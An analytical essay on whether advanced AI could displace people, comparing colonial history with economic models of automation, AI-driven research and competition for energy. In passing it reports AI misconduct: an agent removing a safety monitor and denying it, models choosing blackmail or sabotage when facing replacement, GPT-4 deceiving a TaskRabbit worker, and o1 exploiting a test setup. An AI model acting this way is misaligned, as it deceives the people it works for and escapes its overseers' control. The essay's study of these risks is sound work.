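Written instructions don't guarantee behaviour. The laws that the Spanish Crown wrote in 1512 to protect the Taíno did not prevent their deaths. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rulebook, known as the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. In September it had published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports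 of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said the industry had not solved its problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

#### How reliably training produces the intended goals

Developers usually teach a model by showing it examples of good behaviour, but many different goals can produce the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by training two copies of a small model on identical conversations that expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The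 first copy then favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second favoured pro-American positions in politics. Developers can therefore influence what a model learns from its examples, but they can't infer its values from its good behaviour.

The effects of training can also spread further than anyone intended. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a model gave acceptable answers more than 95 per cent of the time until researchers trained it on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. More than 40 per cent of its answers were then misaligned, meaning they went against its developers' intentions, and some of these were about quite different subjects. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites a finding that even training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

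Other results are more encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a Claude model that sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. Training on thousands of examples of an AI refusing in very similar dilemmas lowered the rate of bad choices only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Conversations in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. Li and colleagues had similar success teaching two open models the reasons behind a set of principles before showing them examples. In tests where an AI agent learned that its company might replace it, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in the other.

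Developers can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and they are getting better at it, but they cannot yet guarantee that the intended goals will hold in situations unlike the training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases close to a test can improve the score on that test without improving behaviour in separate audits. This matters because nobody can safely rehearse a situation in which an AI has more power than the people who made it.

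Ayyubid Egypt is a partial precedent for a society that trained its own conquerors. Its sultans bought boys from the steppe and raised them as elite soldiers, known as Mamluks. The Mamluks raised by the sultan al-Salih Ayyub were loyal to him, but in 1250, a few months after he died, they killed his son and heir. Mamluks then ruled Egypt for more than 250 years. They needed revenue, so they continued to live off the taxes of Egyptian peasants, as the Ayyubids had.

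#### Goals and needs

Choosing an AI's goals does not fully determine its needs, meaning the inputs that the stronger side lacks and wants, because these also depend on the task. An AI system that served its owner faithfully would still need chips and electricity, and it would help the owner get somebody else's land if the owner wanted it.

Developers could go further and deliberately make AI depend on people, for example by building systems that cannot act without human approval, which people could then withhold. But a company would need that approval only as long as it kept the rule, unlike a lord, who could not farm his fields without ploughmen. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to erode such rules.

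Even so, design is the one difference that could stop the mechanism from operating. The argument from needs depends on the stronger side acting on what it stands to gain. It would not apply to an AI system that reliably declined to take people's land, however useful the land was. If developers could make such systems, and their owners could not override them, we could infer very little from the colonial record about what to expect.

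### A technology or a population

AI may not be the kind of thing that has needs. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a tool that people can and should keep control of, and object to treating it as something like a separate species. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies without displacing humanity. They give three main reasons for their view.

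The first concerns speed. A new method has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Electric motors did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, when factory owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

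Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI should be compared with people who have AI, rather than with unaided people as is usual, and they do not expect people with AI to fall far behind. In their view, what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and people have always increased theirs by making tools. By this measure, modern people are already "superintelligent" compared with their distant ancestors.

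Finally, people can control machines without checking every decision, using audits, monitoring, limits on access and automatic cut-offs. An AI system also has to work reliably on small tasks before people trust it with large ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, people would not let it run a factory. If a system only pretended to behave well, Narayanan and Kapoor would treat the deception as an engineering problem that AI can help detect.

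They leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission for anyone asking about conquest. They also say they do not know what would come after the world they describe, in which AI is far more advanced than it is today but people remain in charge.

#### Does slow mean safe?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes the first reason in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users, not the most careful ones. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool for predicting sepsis, but in one survey 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The group expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most, and the companies face few obstacles to using their own latest models.

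In another reply, *AI is not normal technology* grants that AI's effects may come gradually, but argues that this wouldn't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The spread of farming supports this reply. Farming took far longer to cross Europe than electricity took to spread, yet most foraging societies there still disappeared. Slow change gives people time to respond, but they have to notice it and be able to act.

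In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they never meant to make light of the work of adapting to AI, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

#### Normal technologies have hurt people

Even if AI is a normal technology, that might not be much comfort. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* estimates that farming made most people's lives worse for around 10,000 years, and industry for nearer 100. Death rates in Britain's industrial towns rose in the middle of the nineteenth century, especially among children. Vaccines and modern sanitation, by contrast, helped people almost at once. The post's explanation is that technologies which change production or coordination tend to strengthen people who are already powerful, while those that meet a need directly do not.

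This is a good answer to anyone reassured by the word "normal", but it has little bearing on conquest. The malnourished farmers and sick factory workers belonged to the societies that had adopted the new technology. Their suffering shows that a transition can harm its own participants, but it isn't evidence of what those participants did to their neighbours.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the point. They mention the exploitation and harsh working conditions of the Industrial Revolution, and expect AI to bring similar troubles as people and organisations use it to advance their own interests. The stronger side's needs therefore still matter. If AI is only a tool, those needs are its owners', and the weaker side is everyone whose work the owners can now do without. Many black workers and tenants on South African farms lost their homes this way when tractors replaced their labour. If AI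 is only a tool, it can't be an alien power that sweeps humanity aside, but that distinction would have made little difference to the people on the farms.

#### Cheap thinking and new agents

AI might be both a technology and a population. *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes two changes that people tend to conflate.

One change is a glut of cognitive labour. Until recently, useful thinking came almost entirely from human brains, so it was expensive and slow to increase. Grace compares the change to the beginning of farming, because people used to gather thoughts that grew wild in human minds and are now building factories to produce them. Relying on human brains also meant that everyone had some thinking capacity of their own, since each person is born with one brain. Most people sell much of what their brain produces, but they keep some to follow politics, bargain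 and look after their own interests. Protecting those interests becomes harder when someone else can direct far more thinking against them.

The other change is the arrival of new agents, which she calls "guys", meaning beings that understand the world and act in it to further their own aims. A calculator does some thinking but has no aims of its own. Companies are turning AI into agents because an agent is worth more than tools that a person has to operate. Until now, the only way to produce strategically important agents was to have children, so the world's total could not rise quickly. Some societies have taken in many newcomers quickly, and have often worried about it. AI agents could arrive in far greater numbers and with unknown values.

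Grace thinks that either change alone would probably not cause human extinction, and that plentiful thinking would be excellent in itself. She worries that the new agents will end up controlling most of the new thinking.

The first change, the glut, resembles the mechanisation that replaced farm workers and horses. It can make people's work unwanted even if no AI system ever has an aim of its own, so it would still happen if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will remain a tool. Only the second change resembles an arriving civilisation, because it adds a new set of needs to those of the owners.

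### Germs, migrants and hunger for land

Unlike the settlers who colonised the Americas, AI systems don't spread diseases, which killed many indigenous people and made their land much easier to take. They also don't migrate across oceans, as millions of settlers did, and they don't eat, so they don't need the farmland that most settlers wanted.

The lack of epidemics weakens the forecast most. Disease made it much easier to remove Native nations than it would be to remove eight billion healthy people, so judging from the Americas probably overstates how easily AI could displace everyone. But disease played no part in the evictions from South African farms or northern Australian cattle stations. Most of the people evicted survived in poverty, and their experience may be a better guide to what happens when people stop being useful without most of them also dying.

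Copying can add to the number of Grace's new agents as migration added to the number of settlers, but faster. Even when settlers were arriving in the Great Lakes region in large numbers, its population took about nine years to double. A company that has trained an AI agent can start another copy as soon as it has a computer free. However, many copies can share one building instead of each needing a homestead, so an increase in their numbers displaces far fewer people than the same increase in settlers did.

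It is less certain whether AI would seek land, because its demand for energy could bring it into competition with people. If it does not seek land, the table of four cases implies that it would leave people alone, much as farmers left the foragers of the Rhine delta alone until other newcomers arrived. This would not count against the mechanism, which predicts a gentler outcome when the newcomer does not seek land.

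### Few cases, and most of them connected

A forecast needs a record of similar events, and there have been only two transitions on the scale of farming and industry. Suppose, generously to the pessimists, that both went badly for the weaker side. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from very few trials, says that after *s* results of one kind in *n* trials, the chance of the same result next time is

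(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

With two out of two, the rule gives a probability of three in four, which leaves a good deal of room for hope. The rule also assumes that the next event is of the same kind as the earlier ones, which the critics deny. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* raises this objection to its own argument, noting that the right comparison might be the evolution of a cleverer species rather than technological revolutions.

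Counting individual conquests seems to give a much larger sample, but most of the colonial cases belong to one connected story. The same few European states appear in nearly all of them. Planters wanted Cherokee land partly because British mills wanted cotton, and slave traders in Africa supplied workers to islands whose inhabitants had died. If any two cases resemble each other with a correlation of ρ, then *n* of them carry about as much information as

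n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Twenty cases with a correlation of 0.5, an invented figure, are worth fewer than two.

People also choose historical cases already knowing how they ended. Conquests are memorable, but essays about AI rarely mention the long trade between the Agta and their farming neighbours. The post on normal technology acknowledges that farming and industry suggested its thesis, so they cannot count as a test of it. Its author then asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations and whether each could have harmed most of the people it first affected, but acknowledges that this was a leading question.

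Nobody can derive a reliable probability of human displacement from a handful of linked events that writers picked for their drama, so the forecast's figure of three in four deserves no weight.

The evidence for the mechanism comes instead from comparisons within a single society, such as those from Bohemia, Estonia and northern Australia. These comparisons do not depend on how many civilisations have met, or which of them count. Their weakness is that both sides were human in every case. They show how human landlords and employers respond when the weak become more or less useful to them, but an AI system might respond differently, either because its training worked or because it failed.

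## How long AI would need human work

Whether people end up unwanted or employed depends first on how long their work stays worth paying for. History is of little help, because no landlord or factory owner has ever been able to do without workers altogether. Economists have instead modelled what would happen to wages as AI took over more of the work.

### A race between machines and tasks

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats human work as a very large number of small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides and reading students' faces. The tasks differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and every year machines can do tasks that need more. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives when machines can do all the tasks.

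Korinek and Suh assume that a machine does an automated task exactly as well as a person. They also assume that the economy needs some of every task, so doing more of one does not easily make up for a lack of another.

Automation then affects wages in two opposite ways. Handing a task to machines raises output when machines are plentiful, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which makes them less scarce. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the number of machines and L the number of workers. With the values that Korinek and Suh use for how much tasks depend on one another, and with productivity set to 1 for simplicity, output is

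Y = 1 ÷ (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

This holds until Φ reaches K ÷ (K + L). Beyond that point, so few tasks need people that some workers go back to tasks machines can do, where each worker is worth no more than a machine. Output is then K + L.

The table applies the formula to an invented economy with nine machines for every worker.

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share of income |
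|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| **50%** | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| **60%** | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| **75%** | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| **90% or more** | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Wages rise for a long time, peak when machines can do about two-thirds of the tasks, and then fall steeply, although output never falls. If tasks depend on one another more strongly, the drop in wages is more sudden. In one of Korinek and Suh's own examples, wages climb until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks and soon afterwards fall by about 85 per cent. Rising wages are therefore poor evidence that people will continue to be needed.

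#### When machines multiply

The table holds the number of machines fixed. In reality, automation makes machines more profitable, so people build more of them, and this makes workers scarce again. Wages depend on whether automation advances faster than people build machines.

Suppose some harder tasks always remain for people. Let a be the fraction of those remaining tasks that machines take over each year, and G the fastest rate at which the stock of machines can keep growing, which is 18 per cent a year in Korinek and Suh's simulations. There are then three possibilities:

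- If a is at most 9 per cent, half of G, wages and output grow together at a rate of 2a, and labour keeps a steady share of income.
- If a is between 9 and 18 per cent, wages grow at 2(G − a), which is slower than output. With a at 12 per cent, wages grow by 12 per cent a year and output by 18.
- If a is above 18 per cent, wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there.

In the middle case, people earn more every year, but labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. (Korinek and Suh say the share rises to one in this case, but their formulas imply zero.) There is little reason to trust the exact thresholds, since no real economy has sustained growth anywhere near 18 per cent.

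Korinek and Suh then simulate four futures. They take the dates for the two AGI scenarios from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who guessed in 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Assumption | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| **Business as usual** | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise by about 2% a year, like output |
| **Baseline AGI** | Machines can do everything after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
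| **Aggressive AGI** | Machines can do everything after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| **Burst of automation** | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The starting values imply a wage of about 1.4 and a floor of 0.5, so a collapse cuts wages to roughly a third of their starting level. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios, points out that wages can fall if automation happens too quickly, even if it is never complete.

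#### Land, science and reserved jobs

The limited supply of land and minerals makes the outlook worse for workers. It restricts how many machines are worth building, so the stock of machines can no longer grow fast enough to keep up with automation. If a tenth of all income goes to the owners of land and minerals, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after about 25.

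AI that speeds up science has the opposite effect because it raises the productivity of everything, including human work. Wages can then rise even after they have fallen to the level of a machine's earnings. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter but do not combine them in one model.

People could also reserve some jobs for humans, such as judge and priest, or slow automation. In the baseline scenario, a government that wanted the highest wages would start slowing automation around year 14. Wages would then keep growing, but the economy would eventually produce only a small fraction of what it could have.

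Nobody goes hungry in the main version of this model, because one typical household supplies all the labour and owns all the machines. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, a shrinking group may earn rising wages while everyone else's pay falls to the minimum.

### Growth that no longer needs workers

Restrepo starts where Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios end, supposing that AI can do any job with enough computing power and that computing power grows without limit. He then asks what work people would still do.

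Restrepo's answer depends on whether a given kind of work is a bottleneck or supplementary. Bottleneck work, which may include growing food, producing energy and advancing science, must increase for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo suggests the arts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

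AI eventually takes on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it. Suppose they specialised instead, as comparative advantage seems to suggest, with people alone producing food and AI alone producing everything else. The supply of everything else would keep growing while the supply of food stayed fixed, so the economy would soon gain more by moving some computing power into food production. Only supplementary work can be left entirely to people, because a fixed supply of it doesn't limit growth.

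Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, output is roughly

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace every worker, and A is what one unit of computing power produces. Human work and AI now add to each other, whereas before they depended on each other. Suppose there are 100 workers, that replacing each would take one unit of computing power, and that A is 1. With 100 units of computing power, output is 200 and workers earn half of it. With 9,900 units, output is 10,000 and workers earn 1 per cent, although each still earns exactly what he or she earned before.

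#### Would workers gain?

Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Suppose a small group with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce left to live and work in the old way. It would produce what it used to earn, and the rest of the economy would lose what the group earns now. If the group's old earnings were higher, its leaving would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the group's current earnings cannot be lower than its old ones.

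Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, that workers today are not starting from a world without automation. In the invented economy above, for example, the wage is 1 both before any automation and after full automation, which is all that Restrepo's argument guarantees. But workers who start when machines can do 75 per cent of tasks lose three-quarters of their pay by the time automation is complete.

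The argument also weakens if the separate zone needs land or minerals, because it would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that the total of wages and land rents would still rise, but this helps people only if they own the land.

How automation proceeds matters to workers, as well as how far it eventually goes. If computing power is the main limit, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, people who can still do something AI cannot may earn a large wage premium, then lose it suddenly when a new method works. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two, because what limits automation varies so much between jobs.

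### What a strike would cost

In both models, workers can be well paid and still lose most of their share of income. For bargaining, the share probably matters more than the wage, because it measures what the other side loses when people stop working. In a competitive economy, if 1 per cent of workers stay at home, output falls by about 1 per cent times labour's share. At the same wage, that loss could be 0.8 per cent of output if labour's share is 80 per cent, or 0.01 per cent if the share is 1 per cent.

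A general strike, by contrast, stops production as long as even a few essential tasks need people, however low labour's share has fallen. Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, a general strike reduces output only by labour's share, which is 1 per cent in the example with 9,900 units of computing power. Restrepo similarly writes that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

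A few people can have far more leverage than their pay suggests. Crane drivers earn a tiny share of national income, but they can close a port. If AI came to depend on a small number of specialists, those specialists might have strong bargaining power while everyone else had none.

### What AI still needs people for

#### Hands, chips and power

AI systems run on machines that people build, repair and supply with electricity. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and each of its newest models has more than 100,000 parts. Miners, engineers, lorry drivers and electricians in many countries contribute to a single data centre. AI will need at least some of these workers until robots can do their work, though their bargaining power can shrink before all of them are replaced.

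Robots are still few compared with human workers. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, while the world has roughly 3.5 billion workers. Most of these robots repeat a few movements in a factory. More versatile robots might spread much faster, but people would have to build the first few million.

AI systems still have to ask people for help with physical work. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office. The model chose the stock and set the prices, but had to ask staff at a partner company, Andon Labs, to fill the shelves. AI systems have also asked for help with online obstacles. In a test before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the model told a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, that it had poor eyesight, and got the worker to solve a puzzle designed to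 keep bots out. These were experiments, so we cannot infer from them how much work of this kind AI agents buy.

In an extension of their model, Korinek and Suh find that a shortage of chips also keeps people doing tasks that AI could already do, until there are enough chips to replace them. Wages fall as the chips arrive and recover only after the last workers have moved to other tasks.

Thompson and colleagues think this delay could be long. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent around the turn of the century to 4 per cent in 2015–18, although progress has slowed less for chips designed for AI. They also cite an estimate that even if the cost of automation halved every year, employing people would stay cheaper for decades in many jobs that computer vision could do.

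Later results have undercut their doubts about AI's ability, however. In October 2025 they pointed to ARC-AGI-2, a test of how well AI works out unfamiliar rules, on which the best score was then 16 per cent. They thought progress on such tasks might need so much computing power that AGI would be long delayed. Scores on the test have since risen far above 16 per cent.

#### Judgement

People still decide most of what AI systems work on. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude to write software between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well, so expertise was still useful.

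People may not keep this role for long. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems given a published study's code and data could reproduce its results about 20 per cent of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later they had nearly solved this test, though reproducing results is only a first step towards original research.

#### Legal standing

AI systems generally cannot own property or sign contracts in their own name, so a person or a company has to do it for them. A data centre needs planning permission, and a mine needs a licence. AI could therefore still need people's consent after it no longer needed their work.

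Very few people need to give that consent, though. American officials needed a treaty before they could remove the Cherokee, and a small faction's signatures were enough. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* describes a modern version in which, if robots could do the mining, foreign companies would need nothing from a poor country except its government's permission. Whoever controlled the government would collect the payments and have no need to share them, which would make a coup very profitable.

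The essay mainly argues that automation could lock people in poor countries out of the benefits of AI. Rich countries can tax the gains and share them among their own citizens, but they have seldom made large, lasting transfers to poor countries. Poor countries could also lose their usual route to growth. From Britain onwards, almost every country that grew rich began with textiles, an industry that needs many workers and little machinery. Buyers don't care who makes their textiles, so robots would take the whole market once they were cheaper. Rich countries would also lose their main economic reason to admit migrants. A reader objected that there was little evidence of robots undercutting the world's cheapest workers, and this is still a fair point. The essay also concedes that cheap AI could help poor countries build industries for their own markets.

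### How much of its own research AI does

Anthropic's models now do much of the work of making their successors. In June 2026, The Next Web reported that Anthropic said Claude writes 80% of its own code.

AI has taken on research more slowly than coding. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August. The figure for March was 1 per cent, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story. The story adds that AI worked with people on more than 90 per cent of the research and was fully autonomous in none of it. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and the company plans to let outside evaluators check such figures.

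METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees to estimate how much AI is speeding up the company's AI research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

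A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, suggests why AI can write most of Anthropic's code while progress is only about twice as fast. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. If AI makes coding instant, they can spend all their time on the other work and finish at most twice as many projects. Any code beyond that goes into trying out more ideas, many of them poor. In Korinek and Suh's terms, the tasks that AI has not yet taken over hold back the rest, and the people who do them are worth more than before.

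How much AI needs human work could change quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would stop AI research from continuing to accelerate. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly when AI doubles the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

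### Jobs and pay in the United States

If employers needed people less, we would expect to see it first in office work. The first sign would probably be a fall in hiring, since firms can shrink by not replacing people who leave. Working horses disappeared from American farms in much the same way, as farmers bred fewer replacements.

A fall in white-collar hiring would not prove that AI had caused it, because firms also hire less when borrowing is expensive or when they expect a recession.

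In the United States, employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of gross domestic income. This measure of labour's share of income leaves out what self-employed people earn, which is one reason it is lower than the 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues give for workers' share of GDP.

Both models predict that employees' share of income will fall, but so do older explanations. That share had been drifting down for decades before ChatGPT. Gross income also includes the money firms set aside to replace worn-out equipment. AI chips have to be replaced after a few years, so a boom in data centres can lower employees' share even if no worker loses a job. Roughly half of all income still goes to employees, which suggests that employers are still very far from being able to do without them.

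### When could an AI economy sustain itself?

An AI economy could sustain itself if it could keep making its own chips, power stations and robots after people stopped working. Cotra and Mowshowitz both note that a simple extrapolation from METR's findings puts AI far beyond human ability within about a year, though neither treats that as certain. But this extrapolation concerns thinking and research, and even a brilliant AI system would still need people or machines to do physical work such as pouring concrete.

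Restrepo estimates that the world's computers perform about 10²¹ operations a second, based on a 2023 source, and that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. All those computers together would equal only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match eight billion people, computing power would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold. On his figures, it grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2023. At that pace, the growth needed would take roughly 26 to 37 years from 2023, until around 2050 to 2060.

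That date is probably too late. An AI system doesn't have to imitate a whole brain to do a person's job, and better methods can replace computing power. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. A similar improvement in the methods AI uses to do people's jobs would more than halve the number of years in the estimate.

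We can do a similar calculation for robots if we pretend that one robot can replace one worker. At the 2024 growth rate of 9 per cent, there would be as many industrial robots as workers after about 77 years. If the number of robots doubled every year, it would take less than ten years. Annual doubling becomes plausible only once robots do most of the work of building robots, because until then the supply of human workers and human-run factories limits how fast the number can grow.

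Some delays would remain even then. The Next Web reports Anthropic's point that greater intelligence would not make it possible to learn in a weekend what a drug does over decades of use, or to hold an election before the constitution allows it. These delays would slow an AI economy, but they would not give most people any work to withhold.

These calculations give a wide range for how long AI would need human work, from perhaps a decade to most of a century. Office work could lose its value many years before physical work does.

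### What to look for

Since wages can rise until shortly before they collapse, pay on its own is a poor warning. Other measures would be more informative.

| | The need is ending if | The need persists if |
|---|---|---|
| **AI research** | Progress stays fast after a company takes people off planning and review | Adding more AI agents achieves little without more researchers |
| **Physical work** | Robots build and repair robots, chip factories and power lines more cheaply than people do | AI companies keep bidding up the pay of electricians and technicians |
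| **Hiring** | Job losses follow AI's abilities from one occupation to the next, in several countries | White-collar hiring holds up while AI keeps improving |
| **Labour's share** | It falls quickly in many countries, even after allowing for worn-out equipment | It settles near its present level |
| **Strikes** | Long strikes barely reduce output | A short strike by a few workers can still stop a data centre from opening |

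The bottom row is the most direct test, because it measures what others lose when people stop working. It may not give governments and companies a clear answer, since workers who expect to be replaced have good reason not to strike. A collapse in wages would not be conclusive either. In Korinek and Suh's burst scenario, wages collapse in the first few years, but once there are enough machines, people become scarce again because some tasks still need them.

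## Whether people who are not needed would be left secure

People who can no longer hurt anyone by stopping work need some other protection. They might still live comfortably if the stronger side has no use for their property, or if law or politics keeps the stronger side from taking it.

### The price of sparing the Earth

Some people expect AI to leave humanity alone because the solar system is so large. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky replies that a small cost is still a cost. The share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at the same distance. With a radius R of 6,400 kilometres and a distance d of 150 million kilometres, the share is

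πR² ÷ 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in two billion. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligent AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, and asks whether it would leave a gap so that the Earth still got some light. He compares this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't pay $77 towards a goal he has no interest in.

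But Arnault does give money away. One reader of the post put his donations at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77. Another pointed to AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that a superintelligence might care about people a little. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so very slight concern would be enough for a superintelligence to leave us that light. Yudkowsky doubts that AI systems would have even that much concern, and the size of the solar system does not affect whether they would.

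An AI's slight concern for people might also protect them less than it seems to. The Earth has about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets, so an AI that wanted building material would give up far more by sparing the planet than the Earth's share of the Sun's light suggests. It could also keep people alive with fewer resources. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food takes much more light than that, but an AI with a mild preference for human survival could still move everyone into a small habitat and use the rest of the planet. People would survive but lose their territory, as many Native nations did when the United States confined them to reservations.

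An AI system might not want so much energy. Yudkowsky thinks companies will keep building systems that do, because a system that settled in the woods with one solar panel would earn them nothing. His evidence is a security test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a weakness in the test setup and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command to print the answer. This is good evidence that training can make a model persistent, but o1 was persistent about a task somebody had given it, and it did not seek more computers or power than the task required.

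### While AI is confined to Earth

The figure of one part in two billion applies only to an AI that can already use all of the Sun's output. Before that, it would have to build its power stations, factories and launch sites on Earth, where people's needs take up a large share of the available resources. Data centres are likely to use about 3 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030, so an AI that depended on the existing grid and left people what they use would be giving up the other 97 per cent.

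In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein share Noahpinion's worry about energy. They argue that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve than to trade with them. They add that a more powerful AI might be less dangerous in this respect, because it could build fusion reactors and end the shortage.

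Fusion would not remove every conflict, though. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an AI economy started at today's level and doubled its use of fusion power every year, after about 13 years it would give off as much heat as the Earth gets from the Sun. The planet would become too hot for people well before then. To prevent this, AIs would have to move the economy into space or stop its growth on Earth, and if they did not care about people, they would have little reason to do either before the heat damaged their own equipment.

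The Earth could also remain valuable to the AI systems still on it after others had left. In the 1830s the Cherokee held roughly 1 per cent of the territory of the United States, and neighbouring settlers wanted it even though the country had plenty of other land. A loss that is negligible to a whole civilisation may be large for the members who bear it.

### Electricity and memory chips

AI already competes with people for some resources. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives a slightly lower projection, 950 terawatt-hours, up from 485 in 2025.

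This is a small part of the world's supply. IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable output alone will rise by about 1,000 terawatt-hours every year, so data centres would take about a tenth of the extra renewable power over the five years. But their demand is growing quickly. According to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, it rose by 17 per cent in 2025, while total electricity demand rose by 3 per cent. If both rates continued after 2030, data centres would use half of the world's electricity by about 2052. Growth that fast rarely lasts that long, and local grids would run short first where companies cluster their data centres.

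Competition for memory chips has already affected shoppers. The market research firm IDC expects average smartphone prices to rise 28.7 per cent in 2026 and another 16.5 per cent in 2027, or about 50 per cent over two years. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) puts the 2027 average at $682. Long-term contracts and AI orders have tied up about half of the available memory capacity, according to a Chinese report on the same forecast, *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (凤凰网, 2026).

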